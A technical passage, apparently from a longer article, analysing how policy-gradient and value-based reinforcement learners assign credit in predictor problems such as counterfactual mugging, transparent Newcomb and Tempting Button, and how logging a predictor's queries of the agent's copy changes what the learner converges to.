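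Bell and colleagues left policy gradients to future work. The two-term formula has since appeared in a neighbouring field, *performative* reinforcement learning, which studies agents whose deployment changes their environment. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, give the example of a bank whose lending policy gradually shifts applicants' credit scores. Their theorem has the classical term plus two more, because they count changes in the rewards separately from changes in the transitions. Chen, Chen and Li (2024), in *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents*, arrive at the same split for cases like a college whose applicants work on whatever the admissions policy favours. The applicants in these examples don't simulate the bank or the college, but the derivation doesn't depend on why the environment responds, so it also covers Omega.

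With a query, the second term simplifies a great deal. Suppose the environment shows an observation *o′* to the query copy, the copy draws an answer *b* from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o')$, and the policy affects the environment only through *b*. Then

$$\mu_\theta(x \mid h, a) = \sum_b \pi_\theta(b \mid o')\; \kappa(x \mid h, a, b),$$

where κ is a fixed rule for what happens after each answer. Now write *b* into the record of the episode, next to the real actions. The probability of this longer record has one new factor that depends on θ, namely $\pi_\theta(b \mid o')$, and the second term becomes

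$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\; \nabla \log \pi_\theta(b \mid o')\big].$$

A policy-gradient program would compute exactly this if the agent had received *o′* in the episode and taken action *b*. The term for the environment's response is therefore the ordinary gradient for one more action. Schulman and colleagues prove more generally that every sampled variable whose distribution depends directly on θ contributes the gradient of its log-probability, multiplied by the rewards or costs downstream of it. Their theorem holds whether or not the variable is sampled inside a predictor.

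### Counterfactual mugging, worked through

Let *p* be the probability that the agent pays on seeing heads. The query copy runs the same policy, so it also pays with probability *p*, and the expected reward is

$$J = \tfrac{1}{2}(-100\,p) + \tfrac{1}{2}(10{,}000\,p) = 4{,}950\,p.$$

The slope of *J* is 4,950 dollars per unit of *p*, made up of −50 from heads and +5,000 from tails.

Suppose first that the program credits only real actions. In a heads episode, paying earns −$100 and refusing earns nothing, which contributes −50 to the slope. In a tails episode, the agent's only real action is its response to seeing tails, and the program scales that action's gradient by a reward that may be $10,000. But the reward doesn't depend on that action, so by the zero-average fact it contributes nothing to the slope. A single tails episode may make the agent more likely to repeat an irrelevant action,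 but other episodes cancel this out. The total slope is therefore −50, and the agent learns to refuse.

If the program logs the query, the record of a tails episode contains an extra entry, in which the observation is "heads", the action is the copy's answer, and the reward is $10,000 or nothing. This entry contributes +5,000, which brings the total to +4,950, so the agent learns to pay.

A network adjusts *p* through its weights, but this changes little. If a single weight θ sets $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, both slopes are multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), which makes them −12.5 and +1,237.5 at *p* = ½. This factor is positive whenever *p* is strictly between 0 and 1, so the slopes keep their signs. From any starting point in that range, crediting real actions drives *p* toward 0, and logging the query drives it toward 1 with steps 99 times as large.

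In the first of these runs, an agent that starts at *p* = ½ initially earns $2,475 per episode on average. Its earnings fall toward zero as it trains, even though the code has no bug and every update is a correct step up the slope that the program computed. Each time the agent becomes a little less willing to pay, the copy does too, and the program has no term for the resulting loss.

Baselines also work for logged queries. At *p* = ½, answering "pay" on tails raises θ by 5,000 times the learning rate, and refusing leaves it unchanged. If the program first subtracts the average reward on tails, $5,000, either answer raises θ by 2,500 times the learning rate, so the noise disappears. Schulman and colleagues allow a baseline to depend on anything the sampled variable doesn't influence, so the program can use a separate baseline for each side of the coin.

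### Four ways to assign the credit

A developer has more choices than logging the query or ignoring it. The table compares four designs for counterfactual mugging.

| Design | What the training program computes | Slope in *p* | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy, no credit | The gradient for real actions | −50 | Refuse |
| Logged query | The gradient for real actions and for the copy's sampled answer | +4,950 | Pay |
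| Differentiation through *p* | The gradient for real actions, plus the derivative of the payout with respect to *p* | +4,950 | Pay |
| Scoring whole policies | The difference in average reward between slightly different policies | +4,950 | Pay |

A developer gets the **frozen copy** design by default. In the library that Alexander and colleagues released, the copies' answers never enter the true agent's training record. The design requires one extra run of the agent per query and no change to the learning algorithm. It is sensible for their purpose, which was to measure how an existing agent does in such an environment, but it is a bad way to teach an agent to pay.

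Most work on performative reinforcement learning has used a slower version of the same design. The developer deploys a policy, observes how the environment responds, finds the best policy against that response, deploys it, and repeats. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this procedure is meant to find a *performatively stable* policy, one that is best in the environment that results from deploying it, and that such a policy can be much worse than the optimal one. Counterfactual mugging is an extreme case. If the copy pays with probability *q* and the agent with probability *p*, the agent expects 5,000*q* − 50*p* dollars. Whatever *q* is, *p* = 0 is best, so refusing is the only stable policy, and its expected payoff is zero.

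Basu and colleagues compared the two approaches in a gridworld, a small simulated grid the agent moves around in. In 1,000 training iterations, their full-gradient method reached an average return of about 18. One of the retraining methods levelled off almost immediately at a return near zero.

With a logged query, the program has to store the query's observation and answer, then compute a gradient for that answer as it would for any other action. This works with any environment, including one that applies a sharp threshold to the answer or passes it to a program whose code nobody has. The drawback is that the gradient estimate is noisy, and Schulman and colleagues say the noise often grows in proportion to the number of sampled variables. When a language model reasons for several hundred tokens before it answers, each token is a sampled variable, and a single reward has to serve as the feedback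 for all of them.

The query's position in the log also matters, because many implementations credit an action only with rewards that come after it. If the program appends the query to the end of the record, after the $10,000, such an implementation gives the answer no credit and the slope goes back to −50.

In **differentiation through the probability**, the environment reads *p* from the network and pays 10,000*p* dollars on tails. The program then differentiates the payout with respect to the weights, through *p*. Each tails episode gives the exact slope, with no sampling noise from the copy's answer. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) contrasts this direct influence of the weights with reinforcing samples that happened to turn out well.

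Every step in the chain has to be differentiable, and the program has to keep the steps connected. If the environment converts *p* to a plain number before computing the reward, the derivative is lost, and the agent still learns to refuse even though the reward tracks *p* perfectly. The agent also learns to refuse if Omega pays whenever *p* exceeds one half, because the payout then has zero derivative on either side of that threshold. Schulman and colleagues note that this kind of estimator is invalid for step functions. The estimator is also of little use for a model that reasons in text before it acts, since there is no single *p* to read.

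When the response comes from people, a developer has no formula to differentiate and must learn one. Chen and colleagues train a classifier that takes the probabilities an admissions policy assigns to an applicant's available options and predicts which option the applicant will choose. They then differentiate through the classifier, so any error in it carries over into the gradient. To collect training data, the college must first go through a warm-up period in which it deploys policies that ignore the applicants' response. The method also assumes that applicants care only about the options open to them. Chen and colleagues suggest grouping these options into 5 to 20 classes.

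Some methods score whole policies instead of single actions. Evolution strategies, for example, make small random changes to the weights, run full episodes with each altered policy, and move the weights toward the changes that scored well. This doesn't require knowing which decision earned the reward, or even that a query took place. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, point out that such a search still aims at the optimal policy when the environment responds to the policy, because it uses only the relation between a policy and its total reward. They add that ignoring all other information usually makes optimization much harder. In counterfactual mugging, a policy with *p* = 0.5 averages $2,475 and one with *p* = 0.6 averages $2,970. Dividing the $495 difference by 0.1 recovers the slope of 4,950, but single episodes vary so much that each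 policy needs about 650 of them before the difference is twice its standard error. Model size is less of an obstacle than it once seemed, since Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned all the weights of language models with billions of parameters this way. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses the method because its reward depends on how two separate outputs of the same model relate to each other, which is also the case with queries.

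### A logged query is an extra time step

In a different game, the program tosses a coin and shows the agent "heads" whichever way it lands. If the agent pays, it loses $100 when the coin landed heads and gains $10,000 when it landed tails. On tails, the program then erases the agent's memory of the exchange and shows it "tails", and nothing the agent does after that affects the payoff.

This is an ordinary environment, since its rewards depend on the actions the agent takes and its rules don't refer to the policy. It still produces the same observations, actions and rewards as counterfactual mugging with a logged query, and therefore the same gradient. An ordinary environment could not pose the original problem, because payers and refusers act identically on tails. Logging the query adds an action on tails that differs between them. The learner is then trained on the observation it supposedly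 never received in that branch, and the problem becomes an ordinary one with an extra time step.

One can read this as dissolving the puzzle. In the new game, "heads" carries no information about the coin, since the agent sees it in every episode. An agent that updates on it still gives tails a probability of one half, and a CDT agent that knows the rules will pay, because paying causes an expected gain of $4,950. According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, updateless theories are meant for problems in which the payoff may depend on how the agent would act on any input, while updateful theories are meant for the narrower class in which it depends only on the inputs the agent actually got. Logging the query moves counterfactual mugging into that narrower class.

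*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) proves a theorem that supports this reading. Tewolde and colleagues consider an agent that follows some policy and asks, as CDT would, what it would gain by deviating just once at an information set. To value an action there, they multiply the probability of reaching each decision point in the set by the payoff that would follow, then add up the results. For paying on "heads" in the new game, that gives ½(−100) + ½(10,000) = 4,950. They note that this value always equals the slope of the ex ante expected payoff, and they prove as a consequence that such an agent has no reason to deviate from a policy exactly when the policy meets the first-order conditions for a maximum. So when a policy-gradient learner converges on a logged-query problem, a causal reasoner that thinks the query might be its own decision would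 endorse the resulting policy.

The other reading is that logging the query implements the ex ante objective *J*, which is exactly what an updateless agent maximizes. The extra time step is only one way to estimate the gradient of *J*. Differentiating through *p* gives the same gradient without sampling an answer, and scoring whole policies gives it without crediting any particular decision. All three designs share this objective, so it seems natural to describe the trained agent by it. The trained agent also pays when the coin really lands heads, as an updateless agent does.

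Both views appear in a short exchange on the AI Alignment Forum in December 2015. *Some work on connecting UDT and Reinforcement Learning*, posted by IAFF-User-111, shared a draft about updateless decision theory (UDT). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that UDT could not be distinguished from causal decision theory (CDT) or evidential decision theory (EDT) in this setting. If a policy affects the world only through the actions it produces, then conditioning on an action is the same as causing it, and what the agent would do after some observation matters only once that observation arrives. All three theories then recommend the same thing. Separating them would require the choice of policy to be correlated with the outcome in some other way, and Christiano thought this called for a richer model than reinforcement learning normally uses.

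Christiano did suggest one candidate, forgetting. An agent with no record of its past can't be sure which situation it is in, so its choice of policy also bears on which one it is in. The only algorithm Christiano knew people to use in this setting was direct policy search, of which he wrote, "If episodes are independent, this is the same as UDT (not CDT)." The logged query fits this case because the query copy and the real agent face the same observation and neither remembers the other's turn. Bell and colleagues report a similar result from earlier work, in which learners that assign values to whole policies converge on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility.

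This is consistent with the theorem about CDT because the two claims concern different CDT agents. The agent in the theorem counts every decision point it might be at, including the query. An agent that is certain it is the real one, as in the original puzzle, still refuses. Every optimal policy meets the first-order conditions, but some policies that meet them are poor. Tewolde and colleagues construct a problem in which gradient methods stop arbitrarily far below the optimum. This can't happen in counterfactual mugging, because *J* is linear in *p*.

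IAFF-User-111 answered the first objection by pointing out that the model in the draft assigned probabilities to whole trajectories given a policy, and didn't require the policy to affect them only through actions. Christiano agreed, having taken it for a model that maps a state and an action to the next state. But he added that if the model also reflects the agent's uncertainty about its own behaviour, one can't in general write the expected reward as a sum over possible trajectories, because separately trained estimates of an average and of the probabilities used to compute it need not agree. The derivation of the two-term gradient relies on such a sum, so it is safe when the environment runs a real copy of the agent, and less safe when an agent plans with learned guesses about what it would do.

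The two readings give all the same numbers but differ on whether the query copy's turn counts as the agent receiving the observation. If it does, an agent that sees "heads" has an even chance of being in a tails episode, and it pays because paying is profitable. If it doesn't, the agent gives up $100 for the sake of an outcome it knows did not happen. The weight updates are the same under both readings, so training can't show which is correct.

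## What standard learning algorithms end up doing

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate how good each action is and mostly take the one with the best estimate, rather than following a gradient of expected reward. Bell and colleagues worked out which policies such an algorithm can settle on when the environment responds to its policy. In counterfactual mugging it can only settle on refusing to pay, and in transparent Newcomb only on taking both boxes. Storing the queries as training data reverses both results.

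### Q-values

A *Q-value*, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), is an agent's estimate of the total reward it will get if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. Algorithms that learn Q-values are called *value-based*. The best known is Q-learning, which updates one estimate after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big).$$

Here *r* is the reward, *s′* is the next state, α is the learning rate, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the episode ends after one decision, there is no next state, and the update moves the estimate a fraction α of the way toward the reward. SARSA is a similar algorithm that uses the value of the action the agent takes next instead of the highest value available.

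The agent also needs a rule for turning Q-values into actions. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, except that it tries another a small fraction ε of the time. A softmax agent gives every action some probability, and actions with higher Q-values get more. A *temperature* setting controls how random its choices are. Programmers usually lower ε or the temperature as training goes on.

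### Ratifiable policies

Write $q_\pi(a \mid s)$ for the true expected reward of taking action *a* in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. Since the environment responds to π, this is the value of a single departure from the policy that the predictor did not expect. A policy is *strongly ratifiable* on a set of states if, in each of them, it only takes actions whose true value is the highest available:

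$$\operatorname{supp} \pi(\cdot \mid s) \subseteq \arg\max_a q_\pi(a \mid s).$$

The left-hand side is the set of actions that the policy gives positive probability. The term comes from philosophy, where ratificationism is roughly the view that a decision is rational only if the acts it selects look best once one has made that decision. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the sampled action as the act. Philosophers still disagree about whether rationality requires ratifiability.

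Bell and colleagues' main theorem (their Theorem 2) has two conditions:

- The agent is *greedy in the limit*. The probability that it takes an action whose Q-value is below the best by more than any given margin goes to zero.
- Its Q-values are *accurate in the limit*. If its policy converges to some policy π, its Q-values converge to the true values under π.

If both hold and the policy converges, the policy it converges to is strongly ratifiable on every state that the agent visits infinitely often.

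Suppose the policy converges to one that takes action *a* in some state with positive probability, although action *b* has a higher true value there. The Q-values converge to the true values, so the estimate for *b* eventually stays above the estimate for *a* by a fixed margin. A greedy agent's probability of taking *a* then shrinks to zero, which contradicts the assumption that the limit policy takes *a*.

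The accuracy condition is easy to meet. Q-learning and SARSA satisfy it if the agent stores its Q-values in a lookup table, keeps trying every action in every state, and uses suitable learning rates, and if the environment's response varies continuously with the policy. An agent that stops exploring might never find out that *b* is better. For such agents, Bell and colleagues prove only that the limiting policy is *weakly ratifiable*, meaning that the actions it takes are equally good. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state is automatically weakly ratifiable there, so an agent that happened to one-box early and then stopped exploring could go on one-boxing.

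A ratifiable policy can perform far worse than the optimal one. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, the agent takes the first of two actions with probability *p*. Both actions carry a penalty of 100(*p* − ½)², and the first also earns 1. The best policy is *p* = 0.505, with an expected reward of about 0.5. For any fixed *p*, the first action earns 1 more than the second, so the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take it every time, with an expected reward of −24.

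### Asked for $100, or facing a full box

In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen heads gets −$100 for paying and nothing for refusing. These amounts are the same under every policy, because only the payoff on tails depends on what the agent would have done on heads. The coin also still lands heads some of the time whatever the agent does, so the theorem applies, and refusing is the only strongly ratifiable response.

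The theorem does not establish whether the learner converges. Here it does, because the two rewards never change, so the Q-values approach −100 for paying and 0 for refusing however the policy changes along the way. With a learning rate of 0.1 and Q-values that start at zero, the first payment lowers the estimate for paying to −10 and the second lowers it to −19, so refusing has the higher estimate from the first payment on.

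The lost $10,000 shows up only in the agent's Q-values for tails. While the agent still pays on heads half the time, it receives $10,000 in half of its tails episodes, so these values rise toward 5,000. As it stops paying, they fall toward zero. The fall affects every action on tails equally, and the update rule cannot connect it to the Q-value for paying on heads.

In transparent Newcomb, taking both boxes when both are full is better by $1,000 under every policy, but how often the agent sees a full box depends on its policy. If the agent settled on a policy that leaves the $1,000 with positive probability, it would keep seeing full boxes, and by the theorem it would have to take both. It therefore cannot settle on such a policy, even with a perfect predictor. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, even an agent that always takes both keeps seeing full boxes, and the agent ends up with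 an average of $11,000 instead of $990,010. The same argument applies to the hitchhiker, because refusing to pay once in town always saves $1,000.

An older experiment seems to contradict this, but its predictions depended on the agent's action rather than its policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) tested SARSA on a Newcomb-like problem in which an underwater robot chooses whether to repair an oil leak. Whatever the prediction, not repairing yields 1,000 more reward. In 50 runs of 10,000 steps each, SARSA nevertheless learned to repair when the predictor's accuracy was above about 0.75. The predictor had a fixed probability of being right about the action the robot took, so changing a single action changed the likely prediction, and repairing did yield more on average. To interpret a report that a standard learner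 "one-boxes", one has to know whether the environment responded to the action or to the policy.

### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues prove that a strongly ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment's response is continuous in the policy, but a learner may still fail to reach it. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent chooses between two cities, and Death waits in the one where he expects the agent to go. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also optimal. An ε-greedy agent always favours one action, so it cannot converge to this policy.

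Bell and colleagues tested softmax agents on a version of the game in which the best policy goes to Aleppo two thirds of the time. They ran at least 20,000 simulations of 5,000 steps for each of many cooling schedules, and the agents reliably found the right mixture if the temperature fell slowly enough. In a harder game, the agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same action probabilities, and a loss subtracts ten times as much reward as a win adds. In the plotted runs, the ε-greedy agents cycled through the three moves, and the cycles grew longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture that softmax agents never converge in this game either, and they prove that a softmax agent fails to converge in a three-action problem built for the purpose.

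A learner that never settles can do better than the theorem might suggest. In Bell and colleagues' version of the original Newcomb problem, one-boxing earns about 10 and two-boxing about 15 while the policy is to one-box, and they earn about 0 and 5 while the policy is to two-box. Take an ε-greedy agent that estimates each action's value by its average past reward and has mostly one-boxed so far. Now and then it explores by two-boxing and earns 15. Once the average for two-boxing passes 10, the agent switches to it, but the predictor then expects two-boxing and the reward drops to 5. The average soon falls below 10 and the agent switches back. In the long run it makes about one deliberate two-boxing choice for each exploratory one, so as exploration becomes rarer it one-boxes almost all the time. (An agent that starts out two-boxing stays there, because exploring earns it 0.)

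The theorem still holds, since this agent's policy keeps changing. But this exception arises only because two-boxing becomes less rewarding once the agent adopts it. After heads, or in front of a full box, each action's reward doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so the agent has no reason to switch back.

### What the replay buffer holds

Many value-based learners reuse old experience. A deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q-values with a neural network, stores each step in a *replay buffer* and trains on random samples from it. Normally the buffer holds only what happened to the real agent. If the environment also logs its queries, the records for "heads" in counterfactual mugging look like this:

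| Coin | Source of the record | Observation | Reward if "pay" | Reward if "refuse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Real agent | Heads | −$100 | $0 |
| Tails | Query copy | Heads | $10,000 | $0 |

The learner has no column for the source. It sees two kinds of record with the same observation and averages them. Because the coin is fair and the copy has the same policy as the agent, half of the "pay" records come from each row, and the Q-value of paying is

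$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-100) + \tfrac{1}{2}(10{,}000) = 4{,}950.$$

Refusing still has a value of zero, so the agent pays. Whether it pays or refuses depends only on the stored records, since the environment's rules and the update rule have not changed.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the accuracy condition no longer holds. An agent that has really seen heads still loses $100 by paying, and a Q-value of 4,950 is a very poor estimate of that. The agent earns more because its estimate is wrong in this sense. (The estimate is correct for the game with an extra time step, in which the agent sees "heads" on every toss.)

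The result doesn't depend on exact proportions. If a fraction *f* of the "pay" records come from queries, the value of paying is 10,000*f* − 100(1 − *f*), which is positive when *f* > 1/101. An agent trained on a buffer that dropped nine out of ten queries would still pay.

Whether the copy explores matters more. Suppose the copy always gives the answer with the highest Q-value, while the real agent explores. If the agent prefers to refuse, the copy always refuses too, and no query record contains "pay". The only payments in the buffer are those the real agent made while exploring on heads, each of which lost $100. The agent then goes on refusing, even though every query is in the log. If it had started out preferring to pay, it would have gone on paying. Unless the copy explores too, the result depends on which action the agent preferred at the start.

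Logging also works for transparent Newcomb, although the arithmetic is less tidy because one episode can add two records for the full box. Suppose the agent one-boxes on a full box with probability *p*, the copy draws its own answer, and every record carries the reward of its whole episode. At *p* = ½, the "one box" records average $1,000,333 and the "both boxes" records average $334,333. In general, the difference is

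$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 - 2{,}000\,p}{1 + p}$$

dollars, which is positive for every *p*. The $1,000 advantage of taking both boxes is still in the data, but the records of copies that took both boxes and thereby left the real agent with an empty box far outweigh it.

Reinforcement learning algorithms sometimes add experiences that the agent never had. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) describes a common example for agents that use a *reward machine*, a small automaton that tracks progress through a task and determines the reward. After each real step, the learner also updates the value of the same action for every other state the machine could have been in. The machine's rules give the reward for those states, so these "counterfactual updates" are valid samples and Q-learning still converges. They only help the agent learn the usual quantity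 faster. Logged queries change that quantity, because they aren't valid samples of what follows when the agent really sees heads.

### The Tempting Button experiment

The closest published experiment to counterfactual mugging is Tempting Button, and it used no logged queries. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learners on it. Pushing earns 1 on the quarter of turns that have a button, and on the other turns an agent that would have pushed loses 1. For an agent that pushes with probability *p*, the average reward per turn is

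$$0.25\,(2p - 1) + 0.75\,(1 - 2p) = 0.5 - p.$$

An agent that pushes at random therefore averages 0.

The first learner was a Q-learner. The other three, DQN and the policy-gradient methods A2C and PPO, came from Stable Baselines3, a library of standard implementations. Alexander and colleagues left nearly all the settings of these three at their defaults. They ran everything on a laptop, had each agent play 100,000 turns, and repeated the test with five random seeds. The last column below shows the rate of pushing, calculated from each score with the formula.

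| Agent | Average reward per turn | Standard error | Implied rate of pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 0.0004 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 0.001 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | 0.0005 | 99.8% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 0.008 | 74% |

All four did worse than random play. The Q-learner's score is almost exactly the −0.45 average of an agent that has learned to push every button but acts at random 10% of the time, and so pushes 95% of the time.

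These results occur because the agent's hypothetical choices receive no credit. When the agent sees a button, pushing is better by 2 whatever its policy is, so pushing is the only strongly ratifiable response and the theorem predicts what the Q-learner did. On turns without a button, the agent attributes the −1 penalty to whatever action it took, because the environment discards the copy's answer, which caused the penalty.

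The theorem doesn't cover A2C and PPO, but the two-part policy gradient gives the same prediction for them. Real actions contribute +0.5 per unit of *p* to the slope and queries contribute −1.5, so the true slope is −1. A learner that leaves out the queries follows a slope of +0.5 instead, so it pushes more and more.

PPO's better score is more likely due to slow learning than to a partial insight into the rules. Alexander and colleagues also scored the agents on their whole library of 25 environments, where an agent that ignores its environment gets zero. PPO scored 0.07, while the other three scored between 0.52 and 0.61. An agent that has learned little still pushes at a rate closer to one half, which is an advantage in this environment. Faulty code is unlikely to explain the other three agents' results here, since they learned well enough elsewhere.

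Adding the queries to the training data should reverse the outcome. The "push" records for a button would then average 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 and the "don't push" records would average 0.5, so a Q-learner that explored would learn not to push the button. Alexander and colleagues didn't test this, so no comparison in their experiment isolates the effect of the missing credit. The explanation relies on the theory, which the scores fit closely.

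The experiment is also weak evidence about more capable agents. The four it tested were small programs that learned only from rewards, and nobody told them the rules. A person who read the rules could quickly work out that it is best never to push, and a language model might do the same from a description in its prompt. An agent with a long memory might also notice that turns without a button go worse when it has been pushing more, which none of the four could do.

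### Work since 2022

Bell and colleagues presented their results in 2021, and Alexander and colleagues published theirs in a journal in November 2022. Nobody seems to have rerun either set of experiments in 2025 or 2026, with newer agents or with logged queries. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* cites the ratifiability theorem as a reason to look for other kinds of agent, but the agent it tests knows the predictor's rules from the start.

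Theory has advanced more than experiments, mostly in performative reinforcement learning. Performative stability, the goal of repeated retraining, is the same requirement as strong ratifiability on every state. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) studies whether the mixture of all the policies a learner used is stable when its policy never settles. A mixture is *globally stable* if no fixed policy would have done better on average in the environments that the mixture's policies produced. This comparison ignores how the environment would have responded to the fixed policy.

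Mandal proves that a suitable algorithm always approaches a weaker, local form of stability, even if the environment responds to the policy in sudden jumps. Global stability is sometimes impossible, even for mixtures of policies. In counterfactual mugging, randomizing over policies doesn't make paying stable. A fixed policy of refusing would have earned more per episode than the mixture did, by $50 times the mixture's average probability of paying, so only a mixture that never pays is globally stable.

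Chen and Huang instead aim for the optimal policy. Their algorithm scores pairs of whole policies that differ slightly from each other, and it provably reaches the optimum in a reasonable number of steps. The guarantee requires that the environment respond smoothly to the policy, that the bonus for acting randomly be large compared with that response, and that every state occur with at least some minimum probability whatever the policy. Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor violates the last requirement, because an agent that always takes both boxes never sees the large box full.

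## When the queried observation stops occurring

In counterfactual mugging, the coin lands heads half the time whatever the agent has learned, so Omega keeps asking for $100 in new episodes. In transparent Newcomb and the hitchhiker problem, however, the agent's policy determines whether it ever faces the costly choice. An agent that learns to take both boxes stops seeing full boxes, and a traveller who learns not to pay stops reaching town.

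### How the full boxes disappear

Let *q* be the probability that the agent takes one box when both are full. With a predictor that samples the policy once, the expected reward is, as before,

$$J = 1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000\,q - 1{,}000\,q^2.$$

To see which part of this a learner responds to, write *c* for the copy's probability of one-boxing, which is also the probability of a full box, and keep *q* for the real agent's:

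$$J(c, q) = c\,(1{,}001{,}000 - 1{,}000q) + (1-c)\,1{,}000.$$

The slope in *q* is the contribution of real actions, and the slope in *c* is the contribution of the query. Since the copy runs the agent's policy, *c* equals *q*, and the total is

$$\frac{dJ}{dq} = \underbrace{-1{,}000\,q}_{\text{real actions}} \;+\; \underbrace{1{,}000{,}000 - 1{,}000\,q}_{\text{query}}.$$

At *q* = ½ these are −500 and +999,500. A program that credits only real actions uses only the −500, so the agent takes both boxes more and more often, and its average earnings fall from $500,750 per episode toward $1,000.

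In counterfactual mugging, the corresponding slope was a constant −50. Here the slope shrinks along with *q*, because the agent faces the choice only when the box is full. At *q* = 0.01, the box is full in one of every hundred episodes, and the agent leaves the $1,000 behind in one of every hundred of those, so training includes one real case of one-boxing on a full box per 10,000 episodes. If a single weight sets *q* through the same S-shaped function as before, lowering *q* from 0.01 to 0.005 takes about 90 times as many steps as lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05, compared with about 9 times as many in counterfactual mugging.

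Comparing results across policies could correct the agent, but extra records of full boxes alone wouldn't have, because taking both boxes earns $1,000 more in every one of them. While *q* was high, the agent kept finding full boxes and leaving with about a million dollars, and later it did neither. A developer reading the logs could notice this, and so could an agent with a long memory, but only while *q* still varies. Once *q* is close to zero, almost every episode consists of an empty box and $1,000, which is also what the agent would see if there were no predictor and box B were always empty.

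The agent's response to a full box also stops being something that training controls. In a neural network, training on empty boxes changes weights that the response to full boxes also uses, so *q* can drift. If it drifts upward, full boxes come back and the −1,000*q* term pushes it down again. (The ratifiability theorem covers only states that the agent keeps visiting, so it doesn't settle what an agent that never sees a full box would do with one.)

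Every hitchhiker payoff is the matching Newcomb payoff minus $1,001,000. If *q* is the probability of paying once in town, the expected reward is therefore

$$J = -1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000\,q - 1{,}000\,q^2.$$

The constant leaves both slopes unchanged, so everything above applies to the hitchhiker too. But the training record contains even fewer actions. Unlike an agent facing an empty box, a traveller left in the desert makes no choice, so those episodes contribute a reward of −$1,000,000 with no action to attach it to.

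### Three remedies

A developer who notices that the full boxes are disappearing might fill box B in random episodes regardless of the prediction, or randomly flip some of the predictions. The table shows the effect of each change at a rate of 1%, for an agent whose *q* has fallen almost to zero.

| Environment | Episodes with a full box | Slope from real actions | Slope from the query |
|---|---|---|---|
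| Unmodified | 0% | 0 | +1,000,000 |
| Box filled in 1% of episodes regardless | 1% | −10 | +990,000 |
| 1% of predictions flipped | 1% | −10 | +980,000 |

Both changes bring the observation back, but they slightly worsen the result for a program that credits only real actions. In the new records, the agent finds a full box and earns more by taking both, so *q* falls faster than in the unmodified environment. Average earnings rise from $1,000 to $11,000, but only because the agent now gets the million in one episode out of a hundred despite taking both boxes.

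Logging the query is the remedy that works, because it adds the last column of the table to the update. The environment shows the copy a full box in every episode, however the real agent behaves, so the log always includes that observation. The copy also has to explore, as in counterfactual mugging. At *q* = 0.001, the copy takes one box about once in a thousand episodes, and each time the log records a reward of about $1,000,000. If *q* is exactly zero, no such record ever appears, so a developer who starts logging late should first raise *q* a little, for example by making the agent choose at random 1% of the time.

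Forced full boxes are still useful for checking what a trained agent does when it sees one. One-boxing on a full box remains ex ante optimal unless the environment fills the box regardless of the prediction in more than about 99.9% of episodes. It also remains optimal with a noisy predictor, even one that is wrong almost half the time. Noise matters much more for a learner that doesn't average over what it has seen.

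### Judging a policy by its worst case

A Bayesian learner gives each of its hypotheses a probability, and its usual guarantees require that one of them be true. A world containing a predictor that can simulate the agent is more complicated than any model the agent could run, so the agent can't expect its hypotheses to include the true one. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory originated mostly by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, starts from this problem. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Kosoy, 2020) lets a single hypothesis be a set of possible environments with no probabilities attached to the members. Uncertainty without probabilities is usually called Knightian uncertainty. The agent scores each policy by its expected reward in whichever environment in the set is worst for that policy, and picks the policy with the highest score.

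*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* gives an example with two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism chooses new probabilities at every step. The agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average payout rate of at least 0.4. It does so even if the first machine has been paying better, because the mechanism could lower that machine's probability to 0.3 as soon as the agent switches.

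Such an agent needs an unusual way of learning from observations. Diffractor and Vanessa show why with a game in which the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails", without knowing whether it is in an environment called Copy or one called Reverse Heads. In Copy, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, it earns 0.5 on tails whatever it says, and on heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" every time, which has a worst-case expected reward of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for naming the side that came up.

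If the coin lands heads and the agent forgets about the tails branch, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent has no reason to stick to the plan. To fix this, the agent remembers how much each environment was worth on tails, weighted by the coin's probability of one half, which is 0.5 for Copy and 0.25 for Reverse Heads. It adds these amounts to the heads rewards, which are also halved. Saying "tails" is then worth 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads, while saying "heads" is worth 1 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. The worst case is again 0.5 for "tails" and 0.25 for "heads", so the agent says "tails" as planned.

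### The update, applied to counterfactual mugging

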